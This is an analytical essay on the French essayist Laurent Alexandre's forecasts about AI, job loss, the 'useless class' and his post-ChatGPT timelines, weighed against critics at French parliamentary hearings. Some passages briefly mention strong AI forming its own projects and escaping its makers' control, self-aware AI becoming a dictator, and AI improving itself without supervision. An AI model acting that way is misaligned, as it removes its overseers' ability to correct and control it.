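# Laurent Alexandre's forecasts of human-level AI, job loss and a "useless class"

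## Who Laurent Alexandre is, and what he forecast before ChatGPT

Laurent Alexandre is a French urological surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist, known in France mainly for his forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). After his medical training he studied at Sciences Po, took an MBA at HEC and finished at ENA, the college that long trained France's senior civil servants. In 1999 he co-founded Doctissimo, a consumer health website. According to Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, it became one of France's most visited sites, and a national publisher bought it in 2008 for €139 million. He then invested in about fifteen technology companies, including the Belgian DNA-sequencing firm DNAVision, and turned to writing and lecturing. His best-known book on AI, *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), came out in 2017.

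Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, reports that the geneticist Axel Kahn and twenty other researchers signed an article in *Le Monde* in April 2018 against Alexandre's claims about the heritability of intelligence. Kahn called him a propagandist for transhumanism, the movement that wants to enhance human beings through technology. Alexandre already had a mass audience by then. On 19 January 2017 he spoke at the Senate, at a public hearing of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The video, a single fixed shot of about twenty minutes, drew a million views on Facebook in a week. *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2017 profile in L'Obs, put the count at 1.25 million and his lecture fee at between €5,000 and €12,000.

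He made those forecasts before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and he shortened his timelines after the release. Many of the earlier forecasts include dates, some of which have now passed.

### Weak, semi-strong and strong AI

Human-level AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though sources define the threshold differently. Alexandre used an older distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI does narrow tasks. He told Technologist that it can be powerful, but that it does what it has learned from people and stays under their control. Strong AI is general and self-aware, and it can form its own projects and so escape its makers' control.

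Semi-strong AI lies somewhere between the two, though he never precisely defined it. In an interview for the Veolia Institute, the think tank of the French utilities group, he said that whoever controlled semi-strong AI would win industrial battles and could paralyse an adversary's economy and army (English text in Miailhe, *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*). This describes what such a system could be used for, but not how anyone would recognise one.

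Everyone at the parliamentary hearings agreed that the AI of the day was weak. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a research director at the French computing institute Inria, told the rapporteurs that the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol could not have played draughts against a child unless its engineers reprogrammed it from scratch. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, the Assemblée nationale's volume from the inquiry, includes his evidence and Alexandre's.

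Strong AI in Alexandre's sense requires more than AGI, because it includes consciousness. A machine that could do every intellectual job a person can do would still not count as strong if it was not conscious. He seems to have thought the two would arrive together. In his evidence of November 2016 he said that AI would have no common sense until it was strong and conscious of itself. If he was wrong about that, machines could gain common sense decades before anything he would have called strong AI, and his reassurances that strong AI was remote would be little guide to how soon machines could do most human work.

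### Coding and radiology

Alexandre was at first wary of such predictions. In an August 2015 *Le Monde* column, he wrote that scientists had been wrong about AI since 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched the field, and that readers should treat the current wave of catastrophic predictions with caution. He said researchers seeking public money had made promises they could not keep, though he saw real progress since 1995. Gènéthique's *The history of artificial intelligence* summarizes the column.

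Fifteen months later, on 9 November 2016, he gave dates himself. He told OPECST's rapporteurs that it was good for children to learn to code, but that in fifteen years AI would code "mieux et plus vite que les codeurs de niveau moyen" (better and faster than coders of average ability). He added that mediocre human coding "ne résistera pas à l'intelligence artificielle au-delà de 2025" (would not hold out against AI beyond 2025). The Assemblée nationale text reads more like a summary than a verbatim transcript, so some of the wording may not be his. The two dates are reasonably consistent, with AI pushing out the worst coders within nine years and overtaking average ones by late 2031.

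At the public hearing in January 2017, Alexandre said he agreed with Yann LeCun, the French researcher who then ran one of Facebook's two AI branches, that AI would surpass the best radiologists before 2030. He joked that, as a surgeon, he was not settling a professional score with them.

He based the date on two arguments. The first was that robots are expensive and improve slowly, while AI that needs no body is nearly free and improves exponentially, so he expected machines to reach highly skilled mental work sooner than much manual work. The second was that medicine produces too much data for doctors to analyse. Sequencing one patient's genome yields twenty terabytes of raw data and some two million mutations to compare with the reference genome, which no doctor can analyse in a fifteen-minute consultation. He therefore expected medical power to pass to algorithms. He said radiologists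 and physicians would take on new functions, and did not conclude that doctors would vanish.

Alexandre's date of "before 2030" was fairly cautious for the time. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had said that medical schools should stop training radiologists at once, since deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. *Radiologie : pourquoi l'IA n'a (toujours) pas remplacé le médecin* (Mignot and Schultz, 2022) opens with that remark, a year after the five years had passed. Alexandre allowed up to thirteen years. Either he or the press was less careful in the L'Obs profile a few weeks after the hearing, where the forecast is that in ten years a computer's opinion will be more reliable than a radiologist's. That moves the date up to 2027 and lowers the standard from the best radiologists to any radiologist.

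In the January speech, Alexandre also said, again crediting LeCun, that no one could envisage strong AI leading to a *Terminator* scenario before 2035. He was using the point to change the subject, though people sometimes read a sentence like this as a forecast of killer machines in 2035. He argued that Parliament had a more urgent need to consider who owned weak AI, what it would do to the economy, and whether schools were ready for it.

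Alexandre told the hearing that a study of automation and employment by the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, a government advisory body, underestimated AI. Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who had just presented the study, replied that she was struck by so many certainties. She pointed out that engineers had known for years how to automate supermarket checkouts, yet shops still had not finished doing it, because the speed at which a technology spreads depends on profitability and on social and ethical choices. Alexandre protested, "Je n'ai pas de certitudes" ("I have no certainties"). He had said earlier in the hearing that exponential technologies were very unpredictable, but he had also given several dates. The next speaker, the roboticist and entrepreneur Jean-Christophe Baillie, declined to give a date for strong AI. He said that it needed a real theory of intelligence, and that nobody could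 know whether that was ten years off or a hundred.

### Chatbots, trucks, robots and brain implants

The L'Obs profile, published nearly six years before ChatGPT, also has a passage on chatbots. It describes voice assistants such as Siri as only the first signs of conversational robots, which would "sans doute" ("probably", though literally "without doubt") replace call centres, salespeople, notaries and journalists. The passage is the journalist's paraphrase and gives no date for this. Still, it lists fairly specific white-collar jobs, at a time when most of the public argument was about robots.

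On the radio station Europe 1 in June 2017, Alexandre said that autonomous trucks would replace the three million truck drivers and delivery workers in the United States, and that retraining them would be a huge problem over about twenty years. The source is a blog post by the software vendor Alphalyr, *Notre société condamnée à cause de l'intelligence artificielle*, so the wording may not be exact. Since a self-driving truck is effectively a robot, the claim fits poorly with what he had told the Senate hearing in January, that robotics would not change the labour market much.

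He stayed conservative about robots in general. In the Veolia interview, published in 2018, he called the fear of mass replacement irrational in the short term, partly because it assumed that versatile robots would arrive immediately. He said they would not be in large-scale use before 2030 at the earliest ("ne sera pas massivement le cas avant au moins 2030"; Miailhe, 2018, in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*), and that it would take many years to get one that could replace a cleaner.

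In the same interview he named brain-computer interfaces as the technology that would "radically" speed up AI over the next twenty years. He meant devices like those of Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which he described as passing through the blood vessels of the neck to sit beside the neurons and connect them to databases or the cloud. The choice looks odd in hindsight and was a bit odd even then, because elsewhere in the interview he credits the progress of AI to data, computing power and learning algorithms, none of which requires an implant. The idea makes more sense as part of his argument that people would have to upgrade themselves to keep up.

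*La Guerre des intelligences* takes that argument further. Worldcrunch's *Artificial Intelligence will disrupt entire parts of our lives* quotes its prediction that by 2035 people who want to keep up will have two options, biological eugenics and electronic enhancement of the brain, and could choose both. The neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018), reviewing the book in the journal *Hegel*, lists several of its predictions for 2030. Orthodontists would be gone, because software in California could design transparent aligners in minutes from a scan taken by a dental assistant. Doctors would do roughly what nurses do now, and the designers of medical software would hold the real power. Picard thought these prospects were worth reflecting on but "probably exaggerated".

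### What he told doctors

Alexandre made more forecasts about medicine than about any other field, and these are the hardest to reconcile. In a short undated text for doctors, he wrote that by 2030 nobody would be able to make a medical diagnosis without an expert system, because a patient's file would hold a million times more data. In July 2018 he tweeted a video of a Chinese contest between radiologists and an AI and announced, in capitals, that the machine had crushed the doctors.

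Radiology trainees often heard such predictions. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les radiologues remplacés par l'intelligence artificielle* profiles Alexandre Nérot, a radiology resident in Grenoble who chose the specialty in 2016, when some people predicted it would last only another five to ten years. For his thesis, Nérot had built a neural-network tool that detects muscle loss on scans. But he objected to the prediction on legal grounds. Even if AI improved a great deal, he argued, someone would have to answer for a misread scan, and that would be the radiologist, not the company that wrote the software.

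Alexandre sounded much calmer when Le Quotidien du Médecin interviewed him at the end of 2018. He said medicine would remain a fine profession, "pas du tout menacé par l'IA" (not at all threatened by AI). He distinguished between areas of medicine by how much data they produce. In radiology and laboratory medicine (*biologie* in French), where data are plentiful, he said AI "va nous écraser" (will crush us), but the professions would survive, with doctors moving into coordination, management and research. Where doctors decide on little information, he thought it impossible for AI to overtake the human brain in the coming decades, because AI, unlike the brain, needed mountains of data to learn from. He had told Technologist much the same, saying it was highly unlikely that anyone would manage to make AI without mountains of data before 2030.

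In his book, he had likewise written that current AI would soon compete with radiologists but lacked the memory and breadth to match a general practitioner, and that the generation of systems that might do so was barely emerging. In another interview from about 2019, though, he drew a harsher conclusion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, that general practice would survive and the specialties probably would not. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the profession was "not threatened" at all. He may have meant that the title of doctor would last while the work changed completely, but that would be little reassurance to a young radiologist.

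### Which of these forecasts can fail

The forecasts below carry a date, or nearly one, and describe something an observer could check.

| Forecast | Made | Date | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre human coding does not hold out against AI | Nov 2016 | after 2025 | Weak programmers still compete with AI after 2025 |
| AI codes better and faster than average coders | Nov 2016 | late 2031 | Average coders still outperform AI at that point |
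| AI surpasses the best radiologists | Jan 2017 | before 2030 | The best radiologists still read scans more accurately in 2030 |
| A computer's opinion is more reliable than a radiologist's | Feb 2017 | 2027 | Ordinary radiologists still do better |
| Orthodontists disappear | 2017 | 2030 | The specialty still exists |
| AI is not as versatile as the human brain | 2017 | until at least 2030 | Such an AI arrives sooner |
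| Multi-purpose robots are not in large-scale use | 2018 | until at least 2030 | They spread sooner |
| AI does not beat humans at decisions with little data | end of 2018 | "coming decades" | AI does so early |

Even these forecasts are partly vague. "Mediocre" is the vaguest term, because Alexandre set no threshold and a defender could always say that any programmer still in work was not mediocre. The radiology forecasts are about ability. Alexandre expected radiologists to stay and do something else, so hospitals still employing them in 2030 would not refute the forecasts. A program that beats specialists on one set of images would not obviously confirm them either. The orthodontist forecast is easier to check because it is about whether the profession still exists in 2030.

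The last three rows predict limits on what machines can do, so faster progress than he expected would prove them wrong. They matter for judging him because he has a reputation for exaggerating how quickly AI will arrive. Before 2022, he expected AI to be slow to acquire several abilities he thought important, such as common sense, versatility and learning from little data.

Other statements are too vague to be proved wrong in our lifetimes. In the Veolia interview, he spoke of hostile AI emerging "in 20, 200 or 2,000 years". He may have meant that nobody knows when, since he also said in that interview that experts had never disagreed so much about a technology.

 

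The forecast about brain enhancement in 2035 applies only to people who "want to keep up", so people who decline an implant don't count against it. A warning from the January 2017 hearing is also conditional. Alexandre said that if France put everyone whose skills do not complement AI on a basic income, it would be living in *Metropolis* within fifty years and *The Matrix* within a century. France has not done so, so the warning can't be tested. His forecast at that hearing about employment in 2050 is firmer, but it depends on what he meant by complementing AI.

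Alexandre gave no date for strong AI in his evidence to parliament, in his interviews up to 2019 or in the published accounts of his 2017 book. He gave only lower bounds. Worldcrunch reports that he did not expect AI to approach the versatility of the human brain before 2030, and that he thought it would take years, probably decades. He told Technologist that self-aware machines would come "only in some decades' time". Even a dated forecast would have been hard to check, because his definition of strong AI included consciousness, for which there is no agreed test.

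## The argument that some people will become economically useless

Alexandre told the January 2017 hearing that by 2050 everyone who did not complement AI would be "soit au chômage soit dans un emploi aidé" (either unemployed or in a subsidised job). Workers complement AI if their skills become more valuable when they use it. He did not say how many people would fail to complement AI, either at the hearing or in the interviews he gave over the next two years. His forecast could therefore describe a small group like today's long-term unemployed, or a different kind of society in which most people are unemployed or in subsidised jobs.

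Alexandre made parts of this argument in his evidence to parliament, his 2017 book and a few interviews and articles up to 2019, but he never set out the full argument in one place.

### Why cheap AI would divide workers

In the Assemblée nationale text, Alexandre argues that AI will be free compared with biological intelligence, and that when a good becomes free, its substitutes disappear and its complements rise in price. If butter were free, margarine makers would close and bakers could charge more for bread. He says low-skilled work is a substitute for AI and skilled work is a complement, a conclusion he considers inescapable under microeconomics.

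The rule about prices is standard economics, but he left out that a complement stays expensive only if people can't easily supply more of it. If most workers could learn to work well with AI, many would, and the extra pay would shrink. So the divide would last only if many people couldn't learn, and his claims about intelligence would explain why they couldn't.

His claim about skill is less secure. His own radiology forecast counts against it, because radiologists are among the most qualified workers, so qualification can't determine which workers complement AI and which it replaces. He partly conceded this when he said that the link between qualifications and the risk of automation was much more complicated than people had thought ten years earlier. By the end of the speech he was calling for workers at every level of qualification to become complementary to AI.

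Some people, such as cleaners, do work that AI neither replaces nor improves. Alexandre thought it would take many years to build a robot that could replace a cleaner. For his forecast to hold in 2050, either such robots must be common by then, or cleaners must count as complementary to AI simply because they still have jobs. The second reading makes the forecast impossible to disprove, because anyone in ordinary work is then complementary by definition. His book suggested a measure that might have solved this problem, a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", but Luc Picard's review of *La Guerre des Intelligences* describes it as a goal, not a test that anyone could take.

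Alexandre also told the hearing that AI was a new form of capital that cost nothing, that labour would decline sharply, and that the value of very highly skilled work would soar. He counted such work as capital too, because companies pay for it in shares and stock options. As an example, he said WhatsApp's 55 employees had created $23 billion of value in four years, twice as much as the 130,000 workers of the carmaker PSA had in a century. These figures are presumably market valuations, which reflect what investors expect to earn, not how much work a company needs done.

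He gave a better example in an interview with Bloëdt (2018), *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*. An excellent removal man earns twice as much as a bad one, he said, but an excellent AI specialist can win Facebook a hundred million users, worth tens of billions of dollars. This is a good explanation of why pay at the top might rise far above everyone else's. It does not show that people at the bottom will have nothing to sell, since the bad removal man in his example still has a job.

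### Intelligence, heredity and school

Alexandre argued that many people could not become complementary to AI because intelligence is unequal and nobody knows how to equalise it. He told Bloëdt that states can redistribute money through the welfare system, but "pas les points de QI" (not IQ points). He thought that opening the universities and giving everyone the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving diploma, had widened access without making people more intelligent. One French child in three, he said, leaves school unable to summarise a five-line text. He also scorned the idea that people would simply change occupation every few years. He said this is pleasant for an elite that enjoys studying, but that having to relearn everything every seven years is terrifying for people of more modest ability.

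In a later article for Revue Politique, written after July 2023, Alexandre cited results from a French policy that halved class sizes in the first year of primary school in the most deprived areas. The share of pupils in very great difficulty there fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. Compared with a control group, pupils in the small classes gained 0.08 of a standard deviation in French and 0.13 in mathematics. Alexandre called the effect real but very small for an enormous cost. His description fits the figures he gives, but they cover only one policy and one year group, and he used them to support a claim about schooling in general.

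He attributed much of the inequality to genes. In the same article he wrote that DNA determines more than half of our intelligence, citing the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin, and that 64% of differences in reading ability are genetic. He concluded that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had reversed cause and effect, arguing that middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, not because their parents own books.

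Kahn and his co-signatories in *Le Monde* dispute these claims, and Picard, a fairly sympathetic reviewer, also wrote that readers could not take all the book's arguments about IQ literally. Part of the problem is that heritability measures only the share of the differences between people in a given population, living in given conditions, that is associated with differences in their genes. It does not measure how much of one person's intelligence is genetic, or limit what better conditions could do. Some of the book's own examples, as Picard reports them, suggest that conditions affect IQ. Alexandre wrote that average IQ in France fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, and that installing latrines raises a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because it cuts the infections that harm children's brains. A population's genes hardly change in nineteen years, so something else must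 have caused most of any fall that large.

Alexandre told Bloëdt that people should admit genetic disadvantage exists so that researchers can find ways to overcome it, as they have with many inherited health risks. His position is therefore less fatalistic than his critics sometimes suggest. The possibility of overcoming the disadvantage also weakens his forecast, which depends on that research failing or coming too late.

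### New jobs, and how long people would stay useful

Alexandre still expected work to continue. He told the hearing that, as a "centre-left Schumpeterian" (after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist of creative destruction), he was convinced that people would invent new occupations. He told Miailhe that in 1930 the mayor of Palo Alto had begged President Hoover to regulate the technology that was going to destroy American jobs, and that Palo Alto then became the centre of Silicon Valley. He added that nobody could name the jobs of the future, because if anyone could, entrepreneurs would already be creating them.

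This argument is consistent with the 2050 forecast as long as the new jobs go to people who complement AI. There could be plenty of work and still a group that nobody wants to hire. The size of that group depends on what the new jobs require, which Alexandre says no one can know. That may be why he never estimated it.

In November 2016 he told the rapporteurs that weak AI does not automatically complement people, so "le combat social sera le combat pour la complémentarité" (the social struggle will be the struggle for complementarity). He added that complementarity would only be temporary, because deep learning would eventually produce strong, conscious AI that could replace people. In January, however, he called for several decades of work on education and training to secure complementarity, without mentioning that it would be temporary.

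The two statements are compatible if strong AI is very far off. In the discussion after his January speech, he said that he did not expect it "avant plusieurs siècles" (for several centuries), which would leave ample time for people to work alongside weak AI. He then weakened this forecast by recalling an expert who had predicted in 1997 that computers would need one or two hundred years to master Go, when they needed fewer than twenty. Elsewhere he put self-aware machines only some decades away, in which case the training might stop being useful at about the time France finished retraining its workforce.

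In the interview with Miailhe, Alexandre raised economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do, which is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. According to this law, published in 1817, two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. In medicine, this could mean that AI analyses the genetic data of children with leukaemia while nurses look after them. Alexandre agreed that this division was rational in microeconomic terms, but he rejected it because he thought people who specialised in kindness would lose control of the technology. He compared them to a defence industry that makes fireworks in the age of the atomic bomb.

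But this argument is about power, and it doesn't rebut the economic point, since the nurses in his example are employed. He could have made a stronger reply using his premise that AI costs almost nothing. Comparative advantage implies that some work will be worth paying a person to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

### Harari's "useless class" and the yellow vests

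The phrase "useless class" comes from *Homo Deus* (2016) by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who used it for people who are both unemployed and unemployable. According to a review of the book by the business school ESCP, Harari expected that by the 2030s it would be hard to create jobs that AI did not immediately take over. Alexandre was more hopeful about new jobs, but he doubted that everyone would be able to do them.

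It is unclear when Alexandre took up the phrase. His 2017 book cites Harari, but Picard mentions only the earlier *Sapiens* and its account of how our species eliminated the Neanderthals. In his evidence to parliament and his interviews of 2017 and 2018, Alexandre spoke instead of "the least talented", or of children who would be "intellectually handicapped" compared with the AI of 2050. He uses Harari's terms in the Revue Politique article, where he calls a world of "gods and useless" a political nightmare and the wording atrocious. The gods are the masters of AI, and the useless are people who do not understand the new knowledge economy. He writes that everything must be done to prevent such a world and that proving Harari wrong would be difficult.

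Alexandre linked the idea to the yellow vests (*gilets jaunes*), the protesters who began blocking French roads in November 2018, at first over fuel taxes. That December, the opinion piece *Gilets jaunes* (Fillias, 2018) cited his view that AI would "manufacture" yellow vests. In spring 2019, Alexandre wrote in *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie* (2019) that education systems did not understand AI and were rushing children into the jobs it threatened most, "ce qui nous promet bien des gilets jaunes" (which promises us plenty of yellow vests).

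A harsher version came from Olivier Babeau, who had launched the think tank Institut Sapiens with Alexandre and Dominique Calmels. In the institute's new-year note, *2019, vue par Sapiens* (Babeau, Brédon and colleagues, 2019), he described a society splitting into overpaid workers whom companies fight over and people whose skills have become useless ("inutiles"). He read the protests as the anguished cry of a declining former middle class. Babeau called the skills useless rather than the people, but he thought an unemployed driver had very little chance of becoming a data scientist.

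The yellow vest protests are weak evidence that AI was already pushing people out of work. Babeau himself noted that they had started over fuel prices and that the protesters hated taxes. Alexandre had explained popular anger differently in January 2017, when he told the hearing that middle-class incomes in the West had stagnated mainly because of competition from Asia, and less because of AI. His remarks about the yellow vests make more sense as a forecast that AI would add to discontent that had other causes. He had said in November 2016 that populism would grow because nobody was offering prospects to workers with few or middling qualifications.

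### Training, brain enhancement and basic income

At the 2017 hearing, Alexandre proposed reforming schools and vocational training. He hoped that lifelong training would make most people complementary to AI. When he later spoke to Miailhe, he still considered education and training the best way to reduce intellectual inequality, but he no longer thought they would be enough and expected people to use technology to raise their intelligence. In his spring 2019 article, he accused politicians of pretending that schools and training would bring the population up to the level required. He wrote that education "va beaucoup décevoir" (will greatly disappoint) and wanted as much money for research on teaching as for research on cancer.

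As Alexandre came to doubt schools, his argument relied more on enhancement, but he had told Bloëdt in 2018 that no technology could raise people's cognitive abilities, least of all those of the less gifted. In the Revue Politique article, education becomes a "branch of medicine" from 2040, with embryo selection and brain implants, and the welfare state in 2050 equalises intelligence directly instead of taxing incomes. The remedy he trusted most therefore did not yet exist, and if it comes late, the people he was worried about will have spent their working lives without it.

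Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would help such people sooner. Alexandre called it "absolument suicidaire" (absolutely suicidal) in 2017, and said supporters such as the Socialist politician Benoît Hamon were the useful idiots of semi-strong AI. He feared governments would pay people off, keep them entertained and stop trying to make them employable. In the later article he described basic income as a way of parking workers from leaving school until entering a nursing home. Fillias, who shared Alexandre's worry about automation, saw it as a reason to back a basic income designed by the think tank Génération Libre.

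Alexandre did not object to public support as such. He told Miailhe that the least talented would struggle and that "we will need to help them". He also forecast that in 2050 the state would subsidise the jobs of some of the people who do not complement AI. He did not explain what a government should do for people whom training has failed, in the years before enhancement works.

### The objections at the 2017 hearing

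Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée complained about Alexandre's certainties after presenting the employment study that he said underestimated AI. According to the Assemblée nationale text, her council had used a national survey of working conditions to assess how exposed each type of job was to automation, given the technology of the day. It found that fewer than 10% of jobs had enough weaknesses for automation to threaten their survival, and that the content of half would change substantially. She contrasted this with well-known estimates that put between 42% and 52% of jobs at risk. She said those studies counted the jobs that technology destroys but not the ones it creates, and that some treated an occupation as a single block, although machines take over particular tasks.

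She acknowledged that the 10% depended on where the council set its threshold and that the calculation ignored whether automating a job would be profitable. The calculation also assumed existing technology, so it could not show that Alexandre was wrong about 2050. She and Alexandre also disagreed about who was in danger. Her list of the most exposed occupations included cleaners, gardeners and cashiers, whereas he was more worried about people who work with their minds. Alexandre said later in the discussion that the effects would vary greatly between sectors and that AI had already been through two or three "winters" with little progress, which fits poorly with a forecast about 100% of any group.

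Jean-Christophe Baillie thought weak AI would destroy and create jobs in the usual way, but that strong AI might end the need to work, and he asked why that should be a catastrophe. He distinguished work, which people would give up if they won the lottery, from activity, which they would continue anyway. He said a generous basic income was impossible as long as somebody had to do the cleaning, but that robots could remove that obstacle. When the rapporteur Dominique Gillot asked about dignity and social usefulness, he said people could find them in sport, art or keeping the elderly company. Alexandre interrupted, "Les robots le feront mieux que nous !" ("Robots will do it better than us!").

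That is a poor answer, because people don't give up singing or visiting their grandparents when someone else is better at it. Alexandre's remarks to Miailhe about power contain a better one. People whose work nobody needs can't go on strike, and they depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines. Baillie's proposal deals with income and purpose but not with this lack of power. Baillie did accept that things would probably go badly if a large part of the population lost its work overnight, and that the society he proposed would first need a different kind of education.

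Jean-Claude Heudin, who ran a college for internet and multimedia studies, pointed out that the most robotised countries had the lowest unemployment. He admitted that this was only a correlation, and countries with strong industries may simply have both more robots and more jobs. Alexandre did not reply, but he had already distinguished robots from AI without a body, which was an answer to Heudin's point. The computer scientist Jean Ponce then attacked that distinction, saying it was a myth that robots were too expensive to become widespread. Alexandre said that the price of titanium parts does not halve every twelve months, which Ponce called a bad argument.

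Henri Verdier, who ran the French state's digital services, objected on different grounds. He said a machine can do a job that consists of carrying out an executive committee's instructions, but AI is far from threatening work that calls for commitment and creativity. Carrère-Gée fully agreed. On this view, whether people complement AI depends a good deal on how employers organise their work, and the same person could be replaceable in one firm and valuable in another. Alexandre treated complementarity as mostly a matter of individual ability, so he looked to improve schools and brains and said little about management.

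## How his timelines shortened after ChatGPT

In 2023 Alexandre published *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* ("in the age of ChatGPT"), a new edition of his 2017 book. At 473 pages, it is nearly twice as long as the first edition. The book's library summary says the subject is urgent because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to build a superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans in every intellectual field.

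In the Brazilian translation of his book, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT*, Alexandre (2024) keeps his old categories and still classes ChatGPT as weak AI, revolutionary but unconscious. Strong, self-aware AI appears in the last of his three scenarios for the future, as one of several possible dictators. Olivier Jehin, who describes the scenarios in a review of *La Guerre des Intelligences*, adds that it is hard to predict how long any of them would take. The chapter headings give dates for the transformation of schools, with a first phase from 2025 to 2040 and a "transhumanist school" from 2040 to 2060, but they give no date for AGI.

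The forecasts about jobs changed more. Alexandre wrote in one heading that no work is immune to ChatGPT, and in another that GPT-5 will be smarter than 80% of French people, which will create a social crisis. In his Revue Politique article of the same year, he expected this crisis as soon as GPT-5 spread, and he expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 within eighteen months, by about early 2025. His main employment forecast in 2017 had been for 2050.

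He also changed his mind about versatile robots, which he had not expected to be used on a large scale before 2030. He now wrote that AI would soon merge with robotics and that the cost of robots would fall radically, citing projects at Tesla, Google and OpenAI. His new forecast left manual workers such as cleaners much less protected from automation than his earlier one had.

### A few years, then a thousand days

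On 19 June 2023 Alexandre spoke at a Paris conference for politicians of the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's party. The proceedings are in Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025). He described four scenarios in which AI might stall at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, progress quickly without reaching AGI, reach AGI, or go on to a superintelligence millions of times more intelligent than the human brain. He defined AGI as AI that surpasses people "dans toutes les dimensions" (in every dimension). He said that experts favoured the third scenario, and he thought it likely that AGI was only a few years away. He also reported Altman's conviction that superintelligence would arrive before 2032.

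In *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, an interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the magazine that had published his article, Alexandre predicted that AI would overtake the human brain "dans mille à deux mille jours maximum" (in a thousand to two thousand days at most). He did not say how to tell when this had happened. The interview is undated, but he looks back on the rocket launches of 2023, so it probably took place in early 2024. That would put the predicted date between late 2026 and mid-2029. He also expected a large part of the population to end up marginalised, which he called a gigantic "gilet-jaunisation", after the yellow vests.

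The podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he went further at a dinner debate on 28 January 2025, predicting that within a decade human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of what advanced AI could do. He supported this by claiming that AI was gaining one IQ point every four and a half days, or nearly seven a month. In 2023 he had put the gain at three a month.

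These IQ figures are the weakest part of his case. In 2023 he gave GPT-4 a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people. Only about one person in nine thousand would score higher, which is hard to reconcile with a book that puts GPT-4's successor ahead of only four people in five. He may have been distinguishing verbal IQ from intelligence as a whole, but he didn't say so. IQ also measures how rare a result is among people, and a score of about 195 would be the highest among the eight billion alive. Starting from 155 in April 2023, a gain of three points a month would reach that by the middle of 2024, and extra points after that have no clear meaning. The scale also can't express "a thousandth" of an AI's intelligence.

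### Giving up on universities

In 2025, Alexandre and Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), with the milder subtitle "learning differently in the age of AI". In Nicolas de Pape's interview *Laurent Alexandre*, Alexandre argues that degrees no longer earn a premium, that knowledge goes out of date too fast, and that universities send young people "au casse-pipe" (to the slaughter). He recommends teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AIs. He says he would start a company immediately if he were eighteen.

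He had already made the argument about knowledge at the 2023 conference, where he estimated that technical knowledge lasts less than five years on average, so students may find theirs worthless by the time they look for work. He concluded then that France should completely reform its schools and universities, and give children a broad general education and a good command of AI tools. The argument supports that conclusion better than his later one, because it counts against narrow technical courses but hardly against broad ones. Employers also value a degree partly as a sign that its holder is able and persistent, which doesn't go out of date in five years. Alexandre ought to find that point persuasive, given how much weight he puts on IQ.

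The philosopher Olivier Rey, who debated him at the conference, wanted children to learn without AI first. Rey thought technological tools make the intellectually rich richer and the intellectually poor poorer. Alexandre replied that every worker would have to use these tools anyway, and that a company whose managers took three days to do what GPT-5 could do in twelve seconds would go bankrupt. But he also said that using GPT-4 well was as complicated as the mathematics needed to enter Polytechnique, France's most selective engineering school. He recommended that every child spend an hour a day on GPT-4, yet if it was that hard to use well, most of them would still fall well short of complementing AI.

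### The April 2026 hearing and Luc Julia

In 2026 Alexandre and Babeau appeared before a National Assembly mission on AI in education and culture. The mission's report, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), lists them in a round table with the philosopher Luc Ferry, a former education minister. The date, 7 April, and the account of Alexandre's remarks come from Mind Map IA, a web page that summarises a clip of the hearing posted on X, so his words are second-hand. He reportedly urged an end to the denial about AI's power and said that AI already surpassed experts at several intellectual tasks, most visibly coding, where models such as Anthropic's Claude outperformed many people.

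He also singled out Luc Julia, an engineer and the scientific director of the carmaker Renault, as too reassuring. The mission had heard from Julia earlier. According to Mind Map IA, Julia sees AI as advanced software, a powerful but limited tool that people can ultimately control.

Better coding doesn't refute this. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be a tool, because it only plays chess, and only when someone starts it. Alexandre's reply works against anyone who thinks AI performs poorly, but Julia's claim is also about limits and control. Alexandre used to say much the same about weak AI.

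He came nearer to answering Julia in a later interview, where he described AI as an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He wanted rules to stop it from improving itself without supervision or making decisions without permission. A tool in Julia's sense would not need such rules. This objection is better than the one about coding, but it depends on what AI may become, and Julia could accept the rules as a precaution without accepting the forecast.

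The mission did not adopt the advice in the title of *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"). Its president, Roger Chudeau, wrote that some witnesses had predicted the end of work but that most had rejected caricature. The mission's 26 recommendations include a compulsory AI course for every student, which is closer to what Alexandre had wanted in 2023.

### The forecast for 2027

Alexandre also co-wrote his next book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), which is about the French election of 2027. In a 2026 interview about the book, he said that in 2027 AI should exceed the intelligence of "la quasi-totalité des humains" (nearly all humans). The summary printed above the interview says "la totalité" (all of them) and replaces "should" with "will". Either he used both versions or an editor changed the wording. The difference between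 "nearly all" and "all" is substantial, because an AI that outdoes nearly everyone could still be worse than the best specialists, who do much of the work that advances science and technology.

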